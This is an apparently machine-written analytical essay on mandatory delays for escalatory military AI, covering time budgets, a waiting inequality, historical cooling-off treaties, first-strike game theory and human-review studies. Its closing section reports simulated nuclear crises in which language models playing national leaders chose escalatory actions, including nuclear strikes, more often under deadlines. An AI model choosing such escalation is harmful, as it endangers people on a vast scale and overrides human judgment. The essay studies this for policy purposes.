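# Mandatory delays on escalatory military AI, and threats that arrive too fast to wait for

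## What a mandatory delay is and which threats test it

A mandatory delay is a period that must pass between a recommendation or order to use force and the use of force. Some proposals for governing military AI would build such a delay into the machines, or impose it on the commanders who act on a machine's advice. The delay is meant to keep anyone from widening a war because of an error that a little more time would have exposed. But some weapons do their damage before the delay runs out. If a ship's radar picks up a missile thirty seconds away and the rule requires a minute's wait, the crew cannot both obey the rule and defend the ship. A government considering a nuclear strike in the third week of a conventional war, however, could wait a minute and lose almost nothing.

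The proposals mostly concern escalatory actions, meaning those that harm an opponent's people, territory or systems and may widen or intensify a conflict. Bombing the airfield the missile came from would count as escalatory, but shooting down the missile normally would not.

### Three forms of delay

The simplest form of mandatory delay is a fixed timer, which blocks action for a set number of seconds, hours or days. Everyone knows its length in advance, including an opponent, who can plan around it. The timer also runs out even if nobody has learned anything during the wait.

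A hold for confirmation lasts until some fact is established, such as that a second kind of sensor has detected the same missile. Good evidence can end the hold almost at once. If the evidence never comes, the action stays blocked, which the rule's designers want when the alarm is false but fear when it is real.

A hold for approval lasts until a named person or body agrees. Bills that would require Congress to approve any nuclear first use are an example. The wait depends on how quickly the president or an officer can reach the approvers and how long they deliberate. The approvers can also refuse, so the rule gives them a veto.

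Rules can combine these forms, and every hold needs a provision for what happens if nobody answers. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system shows how important that provision can be. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) reports that, by most accounts, Perimeter would notify the General Staff if it detected a nuclear attack and look for a response. If none came, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and send up communication rockets carrying the order to strike. Accounts disagree about how the system worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. On this description, though, a lack of response from the General Staff moved the system towards a launch, whereas an ordinary hold for approval prevents action until someone approves it.

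### Four kinds of action and the time each allows

Debates about machines and the use of force often run together four things that a commander might do.

Interception destroys an incoming weapon without striking whoever launched it. It can go badly wrong, especially when the crew has misidentified the target, but a correct interception harms nobody on the other side.

The equivalent in cyber defense is containment, which means blocking or isolating parts of one's own network. The harm falls on the defender, who may cut off a hospital or a headquarters along with the intruder. Disrupting the attacker's own machines should be classed with retaliation.

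Retaliation is a strike on an opponent that has attacked or appears to be attacking. The second case is the dangerous one because a state that retaliates on a false warning starts a war while believing it is responding to an attack.

First use means using a nuclear weapon before the opponent has used one. No enemy nuclear warhead is in flight at that point, so the decision does not have to be made before one arrives. A collapsing front or fear that the other side is about to strike may still create pressure to decide quickly.

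The time available differs enormously among these cases.

| Situation | Action in question | Time before the harm | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A protection system on an armored vehicle faces an anti-tank rocket | Interception | Hundreds of milliseconds | A rocket flying at 300 meters a second from 100 meters away arrives in about 330 milliseconds |
| A ship's air defense faces a low-flying missile | Interception | Tens of seconds | From 20 kilometers away, a missile takes about 67 seconds at 300 meters a second and about 22 at 900 |
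| Sensors report an intercontinental missile attack | Retaliation | Under 30 minutes from launch to impact | Amoroso and colleagues, introduced below |
| A government considers a nuclear strike in a regional crisis | First use | Hours or days | A rough estimate: diplomacy and conventional fighting set the pace |

The first two rows are calculated from round numbers, not measured from particular weapons, but the times range from a third of a second to three days, a factor of nearly 800,000, so no plausible correction would change the overall comparison. A one-minute timer would last 180 times as long as the rocket's flight. It would use up most or all of the ship's time, about a thirtieth of the intercontinental missile's flight, and about a four-thousandth of a three-day crisis. Leaders would have less than the missile's full thirty minutes to decide, because detection, assessment and communication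 take up much of that time.

Containment has no single place in the table because some malicious software spreads through a network in minutes, while some intruders stay in one for months before doing any damage.

### Why armed forces want AI in these roles

Speed is AI's main attraction here. Software can sort radar returns, compare them with known weapons and recommend a response faster than a crew can, and when the whole engagement lasts less than a second, a crew cannot take part. Fear of a faster opponent makes AI more attractive still. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, described an "arms race in speed", in which each side takes people out of decisions to keep pace with the other, even if both would prefer not to. Chinese scholars had already written of a battlefield "singularity", and some Americans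 of "hyperwar", to describe a point at which combat moves too fast for humans to control. The report warned that the minor accidents and misjudgments that happen in every war could then become catastrophic before anyone had time to step in.

In nuclear warning, by contrast, advocates argue that software gives leaders more time by recognizing a launch sooner. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, doubt that leaders would gain much time. A system that scores very well in tests can still produce a rare false alarm or make mistakes that a human observer would easily avoid, and its users often cannot see how it reached its answer. Because nuclear weapons are at stake, somebody has to check the output, and checking may take at least as long as the time the software saved. The three base this argument on known weaknesses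 of machine learning and give no figures for the minutes gained or lost. If they are right, a hold for confirmation adds less waiting than it seems to, because careful officers would need much of that time anyway.

Horowitz expects governments that trust their ability to strike back after a nuclear attack to take fewer dangerous risks with AI, and governments that doubt that ability to take more, though he grants that the evidence on how militaries will use AI in nuclear systems is still slight. By this reasoning, the states with the most vulnerable arsenals would be the most reluctant to accept a mandatory delay, even though those are the states where it might prevent the worst mistakes.

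Amoroso and colleagues distinguish an inherent shortage of time, such as that imposed by a missile's flight time, from an induced one, which an organization creates by making its people keep up with a machine. Their example of an induced shortage is Israel's reported use of AI to generate bombing targets in Gaza. The example rests on investigations by the magazines +972 and Local Call, whose unnamed sources said that automation had raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. One source said that staff spent about 20 seconds on each target marked by a system called Lavender before authorizing a strike. According to these investigations, superiors set the pace by judging staff on how many targets they produced. A longer mandatory review would have slowed the bombing without leaving anyone exposed to a missile already in the air.

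Hurried reviews of this sort invite automation bias, which Amoroso and colleagues define as deference to a system's recommendations despite warning signals or retrievable information to the contrary. Part of their explanation is that people under a tight deadline and a heavy mental load fall back on quick judgments, and the machine's suggestion is already in front of them. Another part is career risk, since an officer who wrongly overrides the system takes the blame personally, while one who follows a bad recommendation can blame the system. Horowitz adds that the bias changes as a technology matures, with users at first overestimating it and no longer looking for errors, then later perhaps trusting it less than it deserves. More time makes checking possible, but it doesn't remove the officer's fear of being blamed for overruling the system.

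When there is no time for even a hurried review, armed forces can use supervised autonomy, in which the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Specialists call this having a human "on the loop", whereas a system with a human "in the loop" needs that person's consent before it acts. A ship's defensive gun in automatic mode, for example, shoots unless the operator orders it to hold fire. The value of this supervision depends on whether a person can notice a mistake and react before the shot. Against a rocket that arrives in a third of a second, the operator can realistically only switch the system on or off beforehand.

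### Cooling-off periods between states

Diplomats tried to make governments wait before fighting long before military AI existed. The Hague peace conference of 1899 created a procedure called "special mediation", in which each party to a dispute would choose another power to act for it. For thirty days, the parties would stop discussing the dispute with each other while those powers looked for a settlement. According to American Foreign Relations' *Arbitration Mediation and Conciliation*, an encyclopedia article, the conference's convention provided that mediation could not delay mobilization, so armies could still prepare for war during the talks.

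William Jennings Bryan, US secretary of state from 1913 to 1915, wanted longer waits, agreed in advance. He proposed treaties in which two countries would promise to let a commission of inquiry investigate any dispute that diplomacy had failed to settle, and not to go to war while it worked. He expected tempers to cool in the meantime. His *Letter to Senator Stone* dates the first treaty, with Salvador, to 7 August 1913. Schleif (2014), in *Bryan, William Jennings*, counts thirty signatories, while American Foreign Relations lists twenty-nine treaties negotiated and twenty ratified.

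The UK Treaty Series' *Treaty between the United Kingdom and the United States of America* (1914), which Britain signed on 15 September 1914, required both governments to wait for a commission's report before going to war. They were to appoint a permanent commission of five within six months of ratification, so that it would be in place before any crisis. Each would name one of its own citizens and one person from a third country, and they would agree on a fifth member from neither country. They promised "not to declare war or begin hostilities" until the commission reported. The report was due within a year, a limit they could shorten or extend by agreement, and afterwards each side was free to act as it liked.

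In the terms used above, this was a hold for a report, with a timer as its outer limit. The commission had no veto. The whole wait could last more than a year after a quarrel began, because the year ran from the day the commission declared its investigation open. On a natural reading, the promise also allowed self-defense, because a country that resists an invasion has not begun hostilities.

The treaties could not have slowed the slide into war in the summer of 1914. Each bound only the United States and one other country, so none required Germany and Russia, for example, to wait. Germany would not sign one even with the United States. The American ambassador in Berlin reported on 18 July that there was no chance of it, according to the U.S. State Department's *List of papers by topics, incoming papers chronologically under date of receipt*, which summarizes the telegrams. In November, after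 Germany had invaded Belgium, the American minister there reported that Belgium had once been interested in a treaty but now had no time to consider one calmly.

The law-journal article *Effect of Mr. Bryan's Peace Treaties* pointed out that during the war the treaties covered possible American quarrels with Britain, France and Russia. They did not cover quarrels with the powers on the other side. The United States entered the war in 1917 against Germany, which had not signed one, so its entry does not test whether a promised year of waiting would have held. In July 1916 the American ambassador in Berlin reported a remote possibility that Germany might now sign, and warned that it might do so and then start submarine warfare (Gerard, 1916, *The Ambassador in Germany (Gerard) to the Secretary of State*). The United States would then have had to wait a year before going to war with its attacker,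 or at least there would have been a dispute about whether it had to.

One of the treaties was used much later, in a dispute that threatened no war. In January 1989 the United States invoked its 1914 treaty with Chile over the 1976 assassination of Orlando Letelier and Ronni Moffitt in Washington. The two governments then agreed to have the commission decide only how much compensation Chile would pay, and it did so in January 1992, as the United Nations' *Dispute concerning responsibility for the deaths of Letelier and Moffitt* (1992) records.

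The League of Nations, founded after the war, made the cooling-off period a general obligation. Under Article 12 of its Covenant, members had to submit any dispute likely to lead to a rupture to arbitration or to an inquiry by the League's Council, and could not go to war until three months after the award or report. The Council had six months to report, so the delay could last up to nine months, roughly 13,000 times the flight time of an intercontinental missile. Arbitrators had no fixed deadline and had to decide within "a reasonable time". Unlike the treaty with Britain, the Covenant also set a penalty. Article 16 treated a member that went to war in breach of Article 12 as having committed an act of war against all the others, who undertook to cut off trade and financial relations with it.

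Italy tested this by invading Ethiopia. On 7 October 1935 the members of the Council found that Italy had violated Article 12, and sanctions followed. According to the notes to the U.S. State Department's *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*, the sanctions did not prevent Italy from occupying the country and replacing its government, and the League lifted them on 15 July 1936. The League's Assembly voted to dissolve the organization in April 1946.

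## How to work out whether there is time to wait

The cooling-off treaties set the same waiting period for every dispute. When a weapon can arrive within minutes, whoever writes the rule has to work out how much time is available by counting back from the last moment at which a response would still succeed. Whether to use that time depends on how likely the threat is to be real, how much could be learned by waiting, and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

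### The time budget

The calculation runs in this order:

1. Choose one response and find the last moment at which it works, counting from the launch of the attack.
2. Subtract detection, the time before sensors pick up the attack.
3. Subtract assessment, the time needed to judge what the sensors have picked up.
4. Subtract communication, the time needed to reach whoever decides and to pass the order on.
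5. Subtract execution, the time between the order's arrival and the response taking effect.

The remainder is the time budget, which is the longest delay a rule can impose without making that response fail. A negative budget means the response would come too late even with no delay.

One attack can leave a different time budget for each response, because each response has its own deadline. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2022) divides an intercontinental missile's flight into three parts. In the first, called the boost phase, the engines burn for three to five minutes. On a route from North Korea to the continental United States, the warhead then coasts through space for roughly 20 to 30 minutes, and its final descent through the atmosphere takes less than a minute. The table below assumes a 30-minute flight, which fits those ranges. Its times for detection,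 assessment, communication and execution are illustrative round numbers.

| Response | Last useful moment | Detection | Assessment | Communication | Execution | Minutes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit the missile while its engines burn | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Hit the warhead in space | 29 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 12 | 10 |
| Launch missiles from silos under attack | 30 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 15 |
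| Retaliate from submarines at sea | No deadline set by this missile | – | – | – | – | Hours or more |

On these figures, a one-minute timer would be harmless in three of the four rows. In the fourth, the boost phase, the defense is already half a minute late without one. The 15 minutes in the silo row must cover both the leader's deliberation and any delay the rule adds.

The calculation should start with the flight time of a particular missile on a particular route. The American Physical Society puts the flight from North Korea to Boston at about 40 minutes, compared with the half hour usually quoted for an intercontinental attack. The calculation should then subtract the time crews and staff need on a bad night, because using their best drill times would overstate how long it is possible to wait.

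Subtracting the steps one after another is a simplification. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019) describes leaders going back and forth between assessing the situation and weighing options, so some of the steps overlap. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research institute, produced the paper after Congress asked in 2018 for a study of how to give the president more time. The paper also points out that many windows have no exact end. For example, if an enemy used a nuclear weapon in a regional war, the United States might feel pressure to respond within hours or days, as the enemy strengthened its position and allies became discouraged.

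Splitting a response into a reversible part and an irreversible part can leave more time to wait. Bombers can take off on warning and turn back later, so a delay rule could let them take off at once and apply only to the order to strike. Missiles in silos cannot move to safety, which is why Chambers and colleagues expect them to create most of the time pressure. The extra time for bombers is limited because aircraft run short of fuel and crews get tired, as the economist Schelling (1980) pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. An enemy might wait for the planes to land.

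### When waiting is worth it

A positive budget makes a wait possible. To judge whether the wait is worthwhile, a planner needs four quantities:

- p, the chance that the threat is real, given everything known so far
- q, the chance that waiting exposes a false alarm, if the alarm is false
- H, the harm done by acting on a false alarm
- L, the extra loss from responding late to a real attack

H and L have to be in the same units. Losses that a real attack would cause even with a prompt response don't affect the comparison, because waiting doesn't change them.

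Suppose the defender acts at once. If the threat is real, there is no extra loss. If it is false, which has a chance of 1 − p, the harm is H. The expected loss is therefore:

(1 − p)H

Now suppose the defender waits, and then acts unless the wait has exposed a false alarm. If the threat is real, the late response costs L. If the threat is false, the wait fails to expose it with a chance of 1 − q, and the defender does the harm H after all. The expected loss is:

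pL + (1 − p)(1 − q)H

Waiting is better when its expected loss is the smaller of the two:

pL + (1 − p)(1 − q)H < (1 − p)H

Subtracting (1 − p)(1 − q)H from both sides leaves:

pL < (1 − p)qH

The right-hand side is the harm that the wait can be expected to prevent, and the left-hand side is what it can be expected to cost. Multiplying out the right-hand side gives pL < qH − pqH. Moving the p terms together gives p(qH + L) < qH, and so:

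p < qH / (qH + L)

L depends on the time budget. While the budget lasts, a late response works as well as a prompt one, so L is close to zero, the threshold is close to 1, and almost any chance of exposing an error justifies waiting. Once the budget runs out, L jumps. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) builds this jump into a fuller model for intelligence analysts. In each period, the analyst either alerts the decision-maker or waits for more signals, and the loss from failure occurs only if the alert comes too late for the planned response. The analyst also has to estimate when the attack will come, whereas the simple rule assumes this is known.

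If a wait can bring in no new information, q is zero and the rule never favors waiting. A timer that only delays an order while everyone looks at the same screen is close to that case, though the pause may allow clearer thinking. The absence of a signal can also be new information. Blum and Paté-Cornell applied their model to the days before Pearl Harbor and found that the Japanese fleet's radio silence had carried considerable information, which analysts misread at the time. Similarly, if a second radar should detect a missile and doesn't, that is evidence of a false alarm.

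### Two worked cases and some variations

All the numbers below are illustrative, and q is 0.5 throughout.

In the first case, a crew must decide whether to fire an interceptor at what looks like an incoming missile. A wasted shot does little harm, so H is 1. A missile that gets through may sink the ship, so L is 100. The threshold is 0.5 / 100.5, or about 0.005, so the crew should wait only if the chance of a real missile is below about one in 200.

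In the second case, a government receives a warning of nuclear attack and must decide whether to retaliate. It has survivable forces, which are nuclear weapons, mainly on submarines at sea, that an enemy's first strike would be unlikely to destroy. Retaliating on a false alarm would start a nuclear war, so H is 1,000. Waiting might lose some land-based missiles and damage some communications, so L is 10. The threshold is 500 / 510, or about 0.98, so the government should wait unless it is more than about 98% sure that the attack is real.

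| Case | H | L | Wait if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptor, target probably unmanned | 1 | 100 | 0.005 |
| Interceptor, target might be an airliner | 300 | 100 | 0.60 |
| Nuclear retaliation, survivable forces | 1,000 | 10 | 0.98 |
| Nuclear retaliation, vulnerable forces | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.33 |
| Nuclear retaliation, very high cost of waiting | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.05 |

The airliner row shows why a rule should not exempt every interception from delay. The weapon and the time of flight may be the same as in the row above, but a mistaken shot would kill an airliner's passengers, so the threshold rises from 0.005 to 0.6. A rule could allow immediate fire at objects that move in ways only a missile can, and require a check on anything that might have people aboard.

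The answer for retaliation depends even more on whether the forces would survive. If the government would lose its ability to retaliate by waiting, and it values that ability as much as it values avoiding a mistaken war, the threshold falls from 0.98 to 0.33. If it values the ability ten times more, the threshold falls to about 0.05, and under the model it should launch even on a warning that is probably false. Schelling (1960) described the same choice in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*. A government that can launch within minutes must either use that speed and risk starting a war by mistake, or hold back and risk a "dead retaliatory system" if the alarm was real. He wanted governments to escape the choice by spending money on weapons that could survive an attack without warning.

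There is reason to doubt that L could be as large as 1,000. Much of the value of being able to retaliate lies in deterring an attack, and deterrence has already failed by the time sensors detect one. Retaliation can't bring back the cities the first strike destroyed, so its remaining value has to come from what it can still achieve. Chambers and colleagues suggest it might, for example, persuade the enemy to stop or destroy weapons the enemy has not yet fired. A government that expects neither result should give L a much lower value, even if its missiles are vulnerable.

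Chambers and colleagues judged that US submarines on patrol were highly survivable and that an attack on a few US silos would create little pressure to launch. But *Against racing to AGI*, a 2025 paper on competition to build very capable AI, argues that AI could help states find each other's submarines and missiles, and that fast autonomous weapons could knock out command systems. A government that believed this would put a higher value on L, even if its submarines were no easier to find.

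The model also treats a threat as either real or false. Chambers and colleagues thought it extremely unlikely that the United States would launch a massive strike when there was no attack. They saw a greater danger in the middle of a war, when leaders might correctly detect a strike but misjudge its purpose or size and respond with far more force than they needed. For such a case, p should be the chance that the attack is the kind the response was planned for, and q should be the chance that leaders would correct their misreading if they waited.

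### Adding the opponent

So far the chance of attack has been treated as fixed. In a crisis it depends partly on what the other side expects, and a delay can change those expectations.

Suppose two countries can each strike or wait. The table gives one country's losses, and the other country faces the same figures.

| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Country waits | 0 | 100 |
| Country strikes | 20 | 60 |

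Both sides prefer peace, since even a successful first strike leaves the striker with a loss of 20. But if the rival is going to strike anyway, striking reduces the loss from 100 to 60. Let s be the chance that the rival strikes. Waiting has an expected loss of 100s, and striking has an expected loss of 60s + 20(1 − s) = 20 + 40s. Waiting is better when 100s is less than 20 + 40s, which is when s is below 1/3.

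Now suppose a rule makes the country delay its response to an attack, and more of its forces and cities are destroyed as a result. Its loss when the rival strikes first rises from 100 to 140. Waiting is then better only when 140s is less than 20 + 40s, so the threshold falls to 1/5. If the country puts the chance of a strike at 25%, it would wait without the rule, but with the rule it does better by striking first.

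The rival's calculation may change too. If the rule weakens the country's retaliation, the rival loses less by striking first. If that loss falls from 20 to 10, the rival's threshold also falls, from 1/3 to 1/5, even though its forces are unchanged.

Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, called the threshold the "critical risk". He used a simpler version in which the first striker does equally well whatever the other side had planned. With the figures above, his version gives thresholds of 1/5 without the delay and 1/7 with it, so the delay still lowers the threshold. Ellsberg's main advice was to check a military change against every outcome in the table. His example was a proposal to put slow-reacting, unprotected American missiles in Europe. They would have made a Soviet first strike slightly worse for the Soviet Union, but they would also have made an American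 first strike more damaging and been easy to destroy, giving both governments more reason to strike first.

*The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) had already described the predicament behind these figures. In the version in *The Strategy of Conflict*, a householder goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other may be thinking the same.

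Schelling wanted to know whether such fears would reinforce each other until two calculating opponents started a war that neither wanted. In his basic model, they did not. He gave each side a known chance of attacking irrationally and let both choose their best strategy. Both held back when that chance was 0.2 on each side, and both attacked when it was 0.8. The change came at 0.5, with no gradual build-up.

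Fears did compound when he added imperfect warning systems. A frightened government accepts weaker evidence of an attack so that it is less likely to miss a real one. This makes it more likely to launch on a false alarm, which gives its rival good reason to be more afraid and to accept weaker evidence too. In the terms used above, a higher s on one side leads to less waiting, which raises s on the other.

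A delay on initiating war can weaken this loop by reducing the rival's fear of attack. Suppose the rival believes there is a 40% chance that the country will strike first. That is above 1/3, so the rival does better by striking. If a rule requires the country to deliberate for several days before starting a nuclear war, and the rival believes the country will follow it, the rival's estimate for the next few hours might fall to 10%. The rival then does better by waiting. The country gives up the chance of a surprise attack, which it may never have wanted, but keeps its full ability to respond to a real attack.

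A delay on responding raises a country's loss from being struck, which gives it more reason to strike first. But the delay also makes a launch on a false alarm less likely, which should calm its rival. Which effect matters more depends on how well the country's forces would survive an attack. If the delay raises its loss only from 100 to 101, because its submarines would survive anyway, its threshold for striking first barely moves, from 0.333 to 0.328. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling argued that a country able to wait out an ambiguous warning lets its opponent wait too. For a country with vulnerable forces, the same delay may do more to encourage it to strike first than to calm its rival.

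Retaliating on a false warning amounts to attacking first, so a rule that exempts responses from delay has to specify what evidence of an attack it requires. If one sensor's report is enough, the exemption covers the mistakes that the delay was supposed to prevent.

The rival also has to be able to see the delay. Schelling warned that agreements to make warning systems less hair-trigger would be hard to enforce, because so much depends on how long leaders will wait to be sure, which outsiders cannot observe. A timer in classified software has the same weakness. Schelling preferred changes that an opponent could see, such as weakening one's own ability to strike by surprise. He also suggested that the richer side might pay to improve the other's warning system.

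### What the model leaves out

The waiting inequality covers only what happens after an alarm, but a delay rule is in force long before that and may affect whether an attack comes at all. Chambers and colleagues opposed giving up the option of prompt nuclear use for this reason. An attacker who knows that the president could launch within minutes cannot count on destroying the missiles in their silos, or on the United States backing down afterwards. Their evidence was 33 interviews, a workshop and two tabletop exercises, and they describe many of their conclusions as subjective, but the argument still has some force. On the scale used earlier, suppose a delay prevents an expected 5 units of harm a year by catching false alarms, and a real nuclear attack would do 10,000 units of harm. The delay would then do more harm than good if it raised the yearly chance of attack by more than one in 2,000.

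Automation may strengthen this objection. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because they leave people less control. A mandatory delay would give people back some of that control, so if the finding holds for real governments, it would make the threat less credible as well as less likely to be carried out by mistake.

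Treating correlated errors as independent can make p look much higher than it is. Suppose the chance of a real attack in a given hour is one in 10,000, and each of two sensors would certainly detect it but also has a one-in-100 chance of giving a false alarm. An alarm from one sensor means the chance of a real attack is about 1%. If both sound and their errors are independent, the chance rises to about 50%. But if half of each sensor's false alarms come from a fault that affects both, such as corrupted data in a shared computer, the two will sound falsely together about once in 200 hours, and the chance of a real attack is then about 2%. Blum and Paté-Cornell's model allows for dependence between signals, but somebody still has to estimate how strong it is. The same mistake can inflate q, because a second sensor that shares the first one's fault is unlikely to expose it.

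Nobody knows the values of these quantities. There has never been a nuclear exchange from which to estimate H or L, and the chance of an attack during a particular crisis is a matter of judgment. Ellsberg conceded that his framework could not supply answers and was at most "a machine for asking useful questions". He added that officials who rejected such models as too simple often relied on cruder ones they had never written down.

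A planner can still test which conclusions hold even if the estimates are badly wrong. With survivable forces, cutting H to a tenth and doubling L lowers the threshold for retaliation only from 0.98 to 0.71, so waiting is still right when a warning is doubtful. For the interceptor with an unmanned target, multiplying H by ten and halving L raises the threshold only to 0.09, so the crew should still fire at a probable missile. The conclusion is much less stable for vulnerable nuclear forces. With H at 1,000 and q at 0.5, raising L from 100 to 10,000 lowers the threshold from 0.83 to 0.05, so two well-informed advisers could use the same formula and give opposite advice.

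## Whether a pause improves the decision

The waiting rule in the previous section favors a delay only if q, the chance that waiting exposes a false alarm, is above zero. The value of 0.5 used in the worked cases was illustrative. Researchers can't expose officers to real missile attacks to measure q, so the evidence comes from substitutes: drivers taking back control from automated cars, cadets and civilians identifying aircraft, AI models playing the leaders of nuclear powers, and markets that halt trading.

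### How quickly drivers understand the road ahead

A car that drives itself only some of the time must sometimes hand control back to a driver who has been reading or playing a game. An officer who has been watching an automated weapon is in a similar position when they have to make a decision. Researchers have run well over a hundred simulator experiments on handovers in cars, many of them to find out how much warning a driver needs.

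When an automated car asks its driver to take over, the driver reacts much faster than they understand the situation. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of research on these takeovers, defines takeover time as the time from the car's request to the driver's first conscious input. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) say in *Take over! A video-clip study measuring attention, situation awareness, and decision-making* that the average can be as short as about one second in urgent conditions. A driver who grabs the wheel that quickly may not know whether the next lane is clear.

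In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) tested understanding directly by showing 34 people animated clips of highway traffic lasting between 1 and 20 seconds. After each clip, the viewers rebuilt the final scene by placing cars on a plan of the road and marking whether each was moving faster than, slower than or at the same speed as their own.

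The table combines their results with those of earlier simulator studies they summarize. One of these, *“Take over!” How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013), compared warnings of five and seven seconds.

| Time available | What the studies found |
|---|---|
| 2 seconds | Few drivers got through a hazard safely |
| 3 seconds | Viewers placed cars in the correct lane about as well as they ever would |
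| 5 seconds | Drivers were considerably safer than with 2 seconds, but braked and steered more abruptly than with 7 |
| 7 seconds | Viewers' counts of the surrounding cars stopped improving noticeably |
| 8 seconds | Drivers spotted a hidden pedestrian hazard as well as people who had been driving all along |
| 12 seconds | Viewers' estimates of distance stopped improving noticeably |
| 20 seconds | Viewers' judgments of relative speed were still improving |

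Speed takes longest to judge because a viewer has to find a car before tracking its movement. Performance improves gradually between three and seven seconds, so these results show no threshold at five seconds, the minimum that ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* proposes for most lethal decisions.

A delay that suits the average operator could still end before a slower one has understood the screen. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports that Neville Stanton and Alexander Eriksson watched 26 drivers take back control when there was no emergency. The quickest needed 1.9 seconds and the slowest 25.7, though some would probably have hurried in a real emergency.

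In the 2020 experiment, Lu and colleagues also tested decisions. They showed 32 people clips in which a stationary car blocked the lane ahead, and asked whether they would swerve left, swerve right or only brake. People chose badly after one second of viewing. After three to nine seconds, they chose correctly about 75–80% of the time. Longer clips within that range helped little, probably because viewers could see which of the other lanes was blocked only near the end of each clip, so the extra seconds came before the evidence they needed. As noted earlier, a mandatory delay has the same problem when it brings in no new information.

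Better awareness didn't guarantee better choices, either. When swerving right was the correct answer, 31% of the people who chose it left out the car on their left when they rebuilt the scene. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) cites a study by Agrawal and Peeta in which drivers' awareness before a takeover didn't significantly affect their performance, but mental stress worsened it. An officer who has time to study the screen may still decide badly out of fear.

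Driving is only loosely comparable to war. A driver looks at the road, but an officer often looks at symbols that software has already sorted. Looking at a mislabeled symbol for a few more seconds won't correct the label, and wrong labels played a part in the Patriot missile batteries' attacks on friendly aircraft in 2003. An enemy may also disguise an attack, a problem drivers rarely face with other cars. On the other hand, trained crews may recognize familiar patterns faster than the mostly young volunteers in these experiments.

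The driver studies are most useful for ruling out very short reviews. If people need about seven seconds to count the cars on a three-lane road, two seconds will rarely be enough to check a crowded radar picture. The studies don't show whether ten minutes is enough to judge a nuclear warning.

### When a machine has already recommended an answer

An officer reviewing a machine's recommendation has to understand the scene and may also have to disagree with the machine. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested how readily people do so. They surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025, and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries, who had taken the same test in 2022.

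Participants judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. After giving a first answer, they received advice in most trials from what they were told was either an AI system or a human analyst, and they could then change their answer. The advice was sometimes wrong.

In the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation 3.9% of the time, and members of the public did so 9.0% of the time. These rates include trials in which the AI's advice was correct, so they understate how often wrong advice persuaded people. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and AI background.

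Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain the gap, though they can't prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task. In the practice rounds they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public managed 52%, which is close to chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but those scores are an imperfect measure of how confident each person felt about a particular aircraft.

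There is reason to doubt the apparent finding that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would suggest that distrust of AI is a bigger problem than excessive trust. Kahn and colleagues count people as following advice only if they switched their answer to match it, so the "rejections" probably include many people who were right the first time and had no reason to switch when the AI agreed with them. The trial count supports this explanation. The public's total of 1,592 is close to the 1,560 expected if every easier trial with AI advice were included (702 people, five trials each, with AI advice in four of the nine conditions).

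The experiment doesn't show whether more time would have helped. Participants had either ten or seven seconds to identify an aircraft, but the trials also differed in how much of the aircraft they could see, and the article doesn't separate the two effects. To test a delay rule directly, researchers would give officers the same recommendations, some of them wrong, and randomly assign them to review each one for ten seconds, one minute or five minutes. Some groups should receive new evidence during the wait and others none, to show whether time alone helps.

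Kahn and colleagues also question one of the best-known examples of rushed review. They think early reports that operators had only seconds to check targets from Israel's Lavender system were probably wrong, and they attribute the system's use to the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept. If they are right, a longer review might have changed few decisions, because officers with more time could still have approved doubtful targets if the rules allowed it.

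The Nuclear Biscuit, a virtual-reality study by Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt, has participants play a US president who has only minutes to decide how to respond to a nuclear crisis. Such a simulation can show whether people under pressure question the warning or just pick from the options in front of them. To measure the value of a delay, it would also need a group with the same briefing and more time. Even then, participants know that nobody will die, and a real president would have advisers and some prior idea of what to do.

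### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

Leaders may use a pause to consult an AI model, so it matters how these models behave when time is running out. Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* describes 21 simulated nuclear crises in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival states. On each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options described in words. Each option had a score, hidden from the models, that ranged from −95 for complete surrender to 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 for an all-out nuclear attack.

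Nine games were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns. In the other twelve, the models were told that the game would end after 12 to 20 turns and that the side holding more territory then would win. The table gives each model's record against the other two and the average score of the actions it chose.

| Model | Wins, open-ended | Wins, deadline | Average action, open-ended | Average action, deadline |
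|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

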